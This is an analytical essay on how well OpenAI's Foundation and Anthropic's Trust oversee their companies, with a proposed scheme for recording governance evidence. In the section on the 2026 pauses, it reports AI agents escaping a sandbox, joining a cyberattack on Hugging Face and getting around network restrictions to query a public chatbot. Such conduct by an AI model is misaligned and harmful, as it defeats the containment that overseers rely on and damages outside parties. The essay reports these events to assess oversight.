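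Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership still makes the first decision to approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not sit on the board of the business. Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the business board as a non-voting observer, Stokel-Walker reports. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, six votes are enough to replace the directors of the business. Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of the other nine directors, all of whom sit on the business board.

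Besides providing better information, the overlap lets directors who serve on both boards dismiss the chief executive as members of the business board, without using the Foundation's powers. But they may not be willing to do so. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. Fried also said he saw the directors as no more constrained than those of 2023, but he does not expect them to do anything drastic soon.

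The restructuring fixed few of the weaknesses that defeated the board in 2023. Employees can still leave, and their shares may be worth more than before now that the caps are gone. OpenAI still relies on a few suppliers for computing power. But the committee has a narrower power that it can use without dismissing anyone, and an attorney general could take its side.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

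In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing models, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered and stopped the attack on July 20. The decisions it then made look, from a distance, like the kind its governance structure was designed to produce.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power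 as the models being monitored.

A separate worry had arisen on August 7. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It launched the model within days, with additional safeguards.

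The stricter controls soon failed. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it had "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The pause ended on October 1, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

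All the public evidence suggests that management and staff ordered these pauses. OpenAI's account of the August pause uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the committee nor the Foundation. The company again spoke as "we" in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, a safety lead on OpenAI's staff, who announced that the company's strongest models remained stopped. The August rules also let employees stop individual runs. Fortune (2026) reports that the safety, security and research teams must pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

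No public evidence shows that the committee or the Foundation ordered either pause, or that management wanted to continue and was overruled. The committee may have taken part in private. Its members could have asked for a pause, or managers could have consulted them and found that everyone agreed.

Management had many reasons of its own to pause. The attack on Hugging Face was public, lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Altman was already open to the idea. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that he discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join at a staff meeting in September. Any competent company might have paused, whoever elected its board. The pauses therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence for the structure, though they are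 fairly good evidence that the managers of 2026 would accept large costs after a serious incident.

Managers may have paused because they expected the committee to insist, which would be a real success for the structure, but the public events would look the same if the committee had done nothing. A simpler explanation for the August slowdown of Astra is the written rule, which set the threshold before anyone knew which model would reach it. Such a rule can restrain managers without any overseer, as long as they cannot easily change it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Whether the committee can refuse a weaker version matters more for the structure than whether it approved of the pauses.

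The committee's best-known power, a veto over releases, would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, which may well reach training, but it would have to learn about a weak sandbox before an agent escaped. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These would let the committee intervene earlier if it received the documents and could reject them.

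The pauses showed that OpenAI can stop its most valuable work within days and restart it without collapsing, so managers could not credibly tell the committee that a halt is impossible. When the directors removed the chief executive in 2023, the company might have lost nearly all its staff within a week. A temporary halt is much easier for employees to accept, particularly when many of them want it.

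Employees may have become a check on releases. In late September OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee has the power to halt a release, but as far as outsiders know, management delayed this one because researchers objected, so the committee's own power remains untested.

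## What Anthropic's record shows

Anthropic's Trust has never publicly fought with the company's management. As far as outsiders know, it has never removed a director and the directors it elected have never outvoted the chief executive. Its record consists of the people it has chosen, the seats it has left empty, and a few major company decisions in which it may have played a part.

### The Trust after the flotation

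When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the Trust had four trustees and one empty seat. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four: Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist.

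Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of the company's board, and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Their one strong power is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires additional approval. If whoever gives the approval can withhold it freely, the Trust can fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

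Apart from elections, the trustees' role is advisory. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the trustees often attend board meetings and give advice on policy and safety. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, so they gain nothing directly from a profitable release but may still want to keep the salary. The salary threatens their independence less than it would if managers, rather than fellow trustees, decided who stays.

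The trustees have no authority over daily management and cannot order a test, delay a launch or dismiss the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions under undisclosed rules. But the provisions that loops found in the company's certificate give the Trust only advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees can then oppose those actions through their directors.

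To stop a release, the trustees would have to hear of it in time. They would then need four directors willing to oppose the chief executive, and might have to replace some of their own appointees to get them. Management would also have to obey the board's order. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on a risky release.

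### The founders' share

The co-founders effectively control the other three seats. Until the company went public, holders of common shares elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Now a single general vote fills all three seats, and the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote. In August 2026 Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to Weinberg and Pau, and he had previously said that the seven co-founders owned roughly equal shares. Together the co-founders hold perhaps 14% of the company's value but a majority of the general vote.

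A jointly owned company, the Founder LLC, holds the share, so it counts as one block even if the founders disagree. If the LLC decided by simple majority, any four founders would control the block, and the other three would have no more influence over those board seats than ordinary shareholders do.

Dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). One dissenting founder could therefore prevent its dissolution. If all seven agreed, the shareholder vote might add little protection, because the founders' own votes could supply the majority if they count toward it.

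The founders' 50.1% block does not shrink as founders leave. Three remaining founders would hold all of it, as the seven do now. New members could also join them, since Anthropic's registration statement calls the seven the LLC's sole members only "initially". Once fewer than three founders remain, the block would lapse. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until then, and the Trust to run it afterwards.

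If he is right, the Trust's main test may be years away. The current trustees' role in it would mostly be to select people who will later choose those who face it.

### Appointments and empty seats

Nearly all of the Trust's visible acts are appointments. The last two columns of this table show how many trustees and how many of the Trust's directors were in office after each event.

| Date | Event | Trustees | Trust's directors |
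|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the Trust, with Shah, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zachary Robinson as trustees | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 0 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, joins the board | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board | 3 | 2 |
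| June 2025 | Fontaine becomes a trustee | 4 | 2 |
| January 21, 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar becomes a trustee; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
| February 13, 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 | 3 |
| April 14, 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins the board | 3 | 4 |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |
| July 9, 2026 | Bernanke becomes a trustee | 4 | 3 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 3 |
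| October 21, 2026 | Stubbs becomes a trustee | 4 | At least 3 |

The Trust has five authorised positions but has not filled all of them since December 2023. It was also slow to use its power to elect directors. According to the schedule TIME reported, Hastings joined the board ten months after the Trust could elect a second director, and Liddell joined 15 months after it could elect a third.

Finding people with the right experience and no conflict of interest takes time, and a bad director may be worse than an empty seat. But vacancies favour management whatever their cause, because each one removes a vote the Trust would otherwise have on the board.

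Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern, that trustees who can hope for senior positions at the company have a reason to please its managers. A ban on owning shares while they serve does not remove that reason. When Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January, Anthropic (2026) announced that he would return to Stanford University in July. In August he instead became the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted differently as a trustee because of the job.

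### A majority for 38 days

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. This was more than a year before the deadline the company had set in 2023. Zinner dates the Trust's legal power to elect four directors slightly earlier, to February.

Outsiders were unsure which four directors the company was counting. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who pieced together the Trust's history from public announcements, first thought Liddell must be one of them. But the announcement of Liddell's appointment had not mentioned the Trust, while those for Kreps and Hastings had, and Kingston then decided the company was more likely to have counted Daniela Amodei. loops settled on Liddell by process of elimination.

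If the fourth director was Amodei, the majority included the company's president, and the Trust would have had only three votes in a dispute with the founders. The board's composition in October makes Liddell more likely, because loops places both Amodeis in the common shareholders' seats. Even so, two careful readers could not tell from the company's announcements who made up the majority.

The four, whoever they were, served together for only 38 days. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, so the Trust no longer had a majority on the board, though it still had the right to elect one.

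Under the certificate that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided any question on which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion normally fails, so the Trust's directors still could not have dismissed him on their own.

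The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by electing a director, but the seat was still empty on October 7, 138 days after Kreps left. Trustees who expected a serious disagreement with management would probably have hurried, so the delay suggests that they did not expect one. They may have had good reasons not to, but throughout that time the Trust would have had to fill the seat before it could exercise majority control of the board.

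### Four decisions that people cite as tests

Supporters and critics both point to four decisions in 2026 as evidence about Anthropic's governance. As far as outsiders know, management wanted all four outcomes, so none can show how the Trust behaves when it has to overrule management. The decisions differ, however, in what they suggest about the Trust's influence.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published set of rules for dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its risks. It dropped that unconditional promise in a February 2026 revision, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. In the same revision, it added commitments to report publicly on risks.

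The policy had required the board to consult the Trust before approving a change, so the trustees very probably saw the revision in advance. Their opinion of it is not public. Management proposed the change and would almost certainly have made it even if the Trust had not existed. The Trust's directors held at most three of the six filled seats that month, so they could not have outvoted the rest.

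Of the four decisions, this one counts most against the Trust, because people would expect a guardian of safety to oppose loosening a safety rule. But the trustees may have agreed with the company's argument, or they may have objected in private and won the new reporting commitments in return, and the announcement would have been the same in either case.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The decision cost the company revenue, and supporters see it as proof that Anthropic's mission influences its decisions.

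No public account describes the Trust as having a role in the decision to restrict the model's release. Management had strong reasons of its own to restrict it, since a major cyberattack carried out with the model could have led to lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. The restricted release also showed large organisations what the company could build. The founders would probably have made the same choice under an ordinary board.

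The later decision to end the restriction gave an overseer a better opportunity to intervene. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It accepted a risk it had refused two months earlier, in return for a large commercial gain. The release came 18 days after Kreps resigned, when the board was split three to three and the chief executive could break a tie. The safeguards may have justified the release, but outsiders do not know whether the trustees examined them or the directors voted on them.

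Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one.

Dario Amodei publicly led this costly stand on principle, and he would very likely have taken it without a Trust. The pressure came from the government, and management already favored restraint, so the overseers did not have to overrule anyone. Fontaine and Liddell both know Washington well and may have influenced the company's tactics, but it is not known whether they or the other trustees and directors urged firmness or compromise.

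The dispute also shows why a company with principled founders might need overseers. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the American government. On this view, the founders' sincerity is part of the risk, because sincere people may not notice when their principles and interests coincide. The Trust would then have to be willing to tell the founders they are wrong, and its public record contains no example of that.

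Anthropic had a strong financial reason to sell shares to the public. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, comes due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Management would have sought the money regardless of what the Trust thought.

The Trust kept its right to elect four directors, which is the best evidence in its favour from the listing. Companies often simplify their control arrangements before they go public, and some investors would have preferred an ordinary board. But the founders also had good reasons to keep the Trust. Its shares prevent outside investors from electing a majority of the board, and abolishing it just before the listing would have embarrassed a company that advertises its mission.

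The founders meanwhile gained extra votes. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that the company planned to use these votes to "balance the trust's powers". The company was redesigning its governance while the Trust had only three of its five trustees and one of its four board seats was empty. The trustees may have negotiated hard over the new arrangement or simply accepted it.

The listing also gave staff more reason to care about the share price. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of that wealth still depends on the share price. In 2023, a share sale worth far less than these holdings gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Sam Altman back. Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if safety decisions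 hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company.

### A maturing safeguard or a good nominating committee

Anthropic describes the Trust as a safeguard that is developing roughly as planned. When Bernanke joined, the company called it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Much of the record fits this description. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority ahead of schedule and kept it through the company's initial public offering. Only Shah remains of its first five trustees, but the Trust has continued to work. Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently chosen by the Trust, were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October.

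The company also presents Narasimhan's background as relevant to safety. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and drug makers are used to holding back a valuable product until the tests are finished. That experience may be more useful on a board than technical knowledge of AI, because a director's main job is to ask for evidence and judge whether it is good enough.

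The trustees also speak publicly, in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". She says the company will publish such a report every year, which would give trustees who disagreed with management a regular place to say so. However, the company publishes the report and sets the goals it measures itself against.

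In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets much of the same record as that of a body that serves good governance rather than AI safety. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, some at substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate. But he questions whether good management is enough. He thinks Anthropic can probably succeed if AI safety mostly requires competent people who care about it, but that capable directors will not solve the technical problem if it is much harder than that.

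Kingston questions whether the trustees have the right expertise. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that they would have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Kingston reviewed the Trust in 2026, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and the risk of losing control of AI. He credited Bernanke with endorsing a book that warns superhuman AI could kill everyone.

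The appointments support Kingston. Since its launch, the Trust has gained four trustees and apparently elected four directors. None of the eight made a career in alignment research, although Cuéllar had co-led a California working group on frontier AI. Stubbs, who joined after Kingston wrote, is a physicist, though he uses AI in his research and is experienced at judging scientific evidence.

For a rough estimate of how much this might mean, suppose that a Trust focused on safety would choose an alignment specialist for one appointment in four, and a Trust focused on general governance for one in twenty. The chance of no specialist in eight appointments is then about 10% for the first kind of Trust and 66% for the second. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the Trust focuses on safety would lower it to about 13%.

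The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If a Trust focused on safety would choose a specialist just one time in ten, the probability falls only to 39%. A low rate is plausible because few people have the expertise, and many who have it work for AI companies, receive money from them or advise governments about them. Christiano, an alignment researcher, left the Trust for a government post. The eight choices were also not independent, since some trustees took part in several of them.

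The Trust's membership changed as Anthropic was separating from the AI safety movement. Robinson was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism when he left the Trust. Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good, were among the early supporters of AI safety research. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the safety movement that helped create it. Trustees from outside that movement may be more independent of the founders, who shared many of its ideas, but they may also be less likely to recognise a technical danger that the company's researchers have missed.

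Frazier calls the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the character of the five people who run it. He notes that the founders helped select the first trustees. This could preserve the mission, since the founders know what they meant by it, or make the trustees less independent.

The appointments are good evidence that the Trust can recruit serious people and keep a board running, but weaker evidence about what those people would do in a conflict. So far, Mowshowitz's description fits the Trust's visible work better than the company's does, because outsiders have seen the Trust choose respected directors but haven't seen it check how the company develops AI. A good board could still become an effective check in a crisis. Narasimhan or Hastings may well be more willing to stand up to a chief executive than a researcher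 who has never run an organization would be.

### Why investors bought the shares

The public offering raised about $81 billion, a record. The shares sold for $83 and closed on their second day of trading at $88.91, about 7% higher. Buyers accepted almost no say over who sits on the board. They may have trusted the governance structure, been indifferent to it, or believed it would not constrain the company.

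*Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) quotes Hummel, a financial planner, who welcomes Anthropic's separation of "economics and stewardship", two roles that she says people usually conflate. An investor could reasonably pay more for a company whose overseers might prevent a disaster, because a disaster could destroy the investment too. However, Hummel runs a firm with its own social mission, so she is unlikely to be typical.

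Indifference probably explains more of the demand. Bilanz reports that when Anthropic's executives met potential investors before the listing, they emphasised fast-growing revenue and rapidly advancing technology, while the Trust's rules remained largely hidden. If many buyers had based their decision on those rules, the company would have had a strong reason to explain them early. Some large purchases also involved little fresh judgment of the company. Google and the chip maker AMD bought $12.5 billion of the $26 billion in shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside the offering, and Zinner explains that these purchases counted towards money they had already agreed to provide.

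Other buyers may have noticed the Trust and concluded that it would seldom cost them anything. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Investors who believed him fully should have expected expensive delays. But Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that most of its plan for pacing AI development depends on the rest of the industry. An investor who trusted the filing more than the speech could expect few delays that competitors did not share.

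The share price cannot show which of these explanations is right. If investors thought there was a 10% chance that the Trust would one day block a decision worth 20% of the company's value, they should pay 2% less for the shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that discount would be $30 billion, less than a third of the rise in the first two days of trading, and nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without a Trust. The price could therefore be the same whether investors were confident or indifferent. Investors also knew no more than anyone else about how the trustees would behave under pressure, so even a clear price signal would mostly measure what investors expected.

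## What evidence to collect from now on

Because outsiders can learn so little about the Trust from the share price, they have to watch the overseers themselves. Most people wait until something happens at a company, and then supporters and critics explain why it fits what they already believed. Medical researchers avoid this by registering, before a trial starts, which outcome would count as success. Outsiders can likewise record in advance what would count as success for a governance structure, which would take only a few days of work a year.

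### Criteria written in advance

The method tests one claim at a time. The claim that most needs testing is that the overseers would use their power in a conflict case, because documents cannot settle it. The observer lists events that could happen in the next three years, estimates how probable each would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then dates and publishes the list. It helps if a supporter and a critic each estimate the probabilities, because the events on which their estimates agree are the ones that could later change somebody's mind.

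Each event needs a definition precise enough that two observers would record the same thing. "A costly refusal" is too vague. A better definition requires that management asked to release a model, the overseers delayed the release by at least a month, and management obeyed. Only events that happen after forecasters estimate their probability count, because forecasters already know about earlier ones.

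The observer keeps a log with the date of each event, the source, who wanted the outcome, and which version of the rules applied. The observer also records absences, such as a board seat that is still empty. If the company changes a key rule, the observer starts a new log.

Finally, the observer revises the estimate on dates fixed in advance rather than in response to dramatic events. At Anthropic, natural dates include the release of the yearly benefit report, quarterly results, and the proxy statement, which a listed company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. Sharma proposes a missed revenue target as a test of the power to pause a release. This is a good criterion because everyone will know on the day whether the company missed the target.

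### Ten events to watch for

The percentages in this table are rough judgments, and readers who disagree can replace them with their own. The last column gives the likelihood ratio. Events with a ratio near 1 provide hardly any evidence.

| Event within three years | Probability if the overseers would act | Probability if they would not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers block a release that management wants, and management obeys | 15% | 2% | 7.5 |
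| Overseers publish their reasons for a decision that management opposed | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| A delay ordered by the overseers survives a missed revenue target | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| The company publishes every agreement that binds the overseers | 60% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Management announces a safety delay on its own initiative | 80% | 70% | 1.1 |
| The overseers' yearly commentary praises the company | 85% | 95% | 0.9 |
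| A director loses their seat after dissenting from management | 4% | 6% | 0.7 |
| A seat that the overseers fill stays empty for more than six months | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| A departing overseer takes a paid job at the company | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Management loosens a safety rule shortly before it would bind, and the overseers do not object publicly | 15% | 50% | 0.3 |

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 50%, then records a long vacancy, a delay that management chose, and the publication of every agreement. Ignoring events that did not happen, these three together lower the probability only to about 43%. A single refusal that management obeyed would then raise it to about 85%. Several events from one dispute should count as one because they are not independent.

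The removal of a dissenting director is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because directors have to dissent before anyone can punish them for it, and in a failing structure few would. Who removed the director, and why, is more informative than the removal itself. If shareholders forced out a director whom the Trust had elected, that would show that the Trust could not protect its own people. If the trustees removed a director for giving in to management, the same log entry would be evidence in the trustees' favour.

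Published reasons get a high ratio because overseers who have given in to a company rarely want to explain why. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that publishing substantive decisions sets precedents, invites criticism and helps show that an institution has avoided capture. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings, so anyone can count how often it ruled against Meta, which nobody can do for Anthropic's trustees.

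Recording when a company loosens its rules is harder than it looks, because adding detail to a rule can close loopholes or open them. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones. An observer who saved the old wording, and wrote down beforehand what would cross each threshold, can check whether the new wording would have allowed a model that the old wording ruled out.

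A recent announcement illustrates how to read an event near the middle of the table. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that more than 100 technical employees are moving to alignment work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

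The delay may well make the next model safer. But the chief executive announced it, nothing public suggests that the trustees or directors demanded it, and investors bid up the shares, which suggests they weren't pressing for an earlier release. The delay therefore belongs in the row for delays that management chooses. Testimony or minutes showing that directors had insisted on it would move it close to the top.

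### Where the evidence would appear

More evidence about Anthropic's governance has become public since the company went public. When a director resigns over a disagreement, the company must now report the resignation within four business days, describe the disagreement, and file any letter the director wrote about it. Its proxy statement must give the number of board meetings and name directors who attended fewer than three quarters of their meetings. Changes to the certificate of incorporation also become public quickly.

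These rules cover directors and senior officers. Anthropic's trustees are neither, so a trustee who resigned in protest would not automatically trigger the same report. Directors can also avoid the report by leaving for "personal reasons". For a trustee who wants outsiders to trust the structure, the first useful step would be to promise in advance to publish a letter when they leave.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so it discloses less to outsiders. Ellen Aprill, the emerita tax professor, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because it has to disclose so little. Like other American charities, the OpenAI Foundation must file a yearly tax return that lists its directors and their pay, but the return can arrive almost a year after the period it covers. The attorneys general receive more information, including advance notice of changes, but the public may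 never see it.

Benefit reports are useful mainly when compared over several years. The company chooses its own goals, so a single report mostly describes what the company is proud of. An observer can record each year's goals and check which ones are missing the next year. The trustees' commentary is also worth comparing from year to year, since a first criticism would be informative in a way that routine praise is not.

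California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes it easier to see when a company loosens its safety rules. Large developers must publish their safety framework and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so most of the information about developers' conduct goes to officials rather than the public.

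The same law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and report dangers. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company, and directors must normally hear of the reports at least once a quarter. This gives a board a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. The requirement to inform directors doesn't extend to Anthropic's trustees, who would have to hear of reports from the directors they elected. Outsiders learn of a whistleblower's report only if it leaks or ends in a lawsuit, so a year with no known report, like a year with no boardroom fight, is little evidence of whether the governance works.

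Independent ratings summarize much of this evidence as a grade. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. A panel of outside experts reads public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then gives letter grades in six areas. The governance and accountability area covers a company's legal structure and mandate, its whistleblowing policy, and its record of letting staff raise concerns.

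In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received A− for governance, OpenAI C− and Google DeepMind D. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received C+ overall, and Google DeepMind C. The governance grade includes the whistleblowing record, which measures conduct, but most of the grade depends on documents. When Anthropic got its A−, the Trust had filled only two of the three board seats it was entitled to fill, and one of the five trustee positions was empty. A high grade is good evidence that a company has written serious rules. The panel had no conflict case to grade at Anthropic, and it gave these grades before the events of 2026.

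### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can see things that no filing contains. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks several times in 2026. Its access and its rights to publish varied between reviews.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a survey on the use of the company's models. METR's (2026) September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, all provided by Anthropic. METR added a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the text, but METR approved the final version.

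In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report for August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The November work went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer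 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose any removal and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

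METR also compared Anthropic's public statements in August with its private ones. In its public risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

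METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it looked as if the threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and adds that the result did not surprise him.

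The public sentence was accurate on Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out the most important doubt on a question where the company had set itself a threshold. Anyone judging the structure needs to know which version the trustees read, and no public account settles this. If they saw only the public wording, they knew less than the managers they oversee. Anthropic let METR read the private version and publish the criticism, which is real evidence of openness by management but not evidence about the trustees.

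The removed evidence has since become the subject of a dispute. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He pointed out that a reason for keeping material from competitors does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Mowshowitz, who would accept the redactions if the alternative were no report at all, wants Congress to subpoena the company.

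### Gadinis's independent evaluator

Gadinis would make outside evaluation a regular part of how Anthropic is held to account, because companies and the people who run them often hide failures. At Equity Funding in 1973, Enron in 2001, Lehman Brothers in 2008 and FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. At an AI company, even insiders may not know about a failure. Anthropic warns that it could lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. An independent evaluator would look for failures that nobody inside has noticed or wants to report.

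Gadinis acknowledges that Anthropic is already working on something like this. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) even if its rivals do not.

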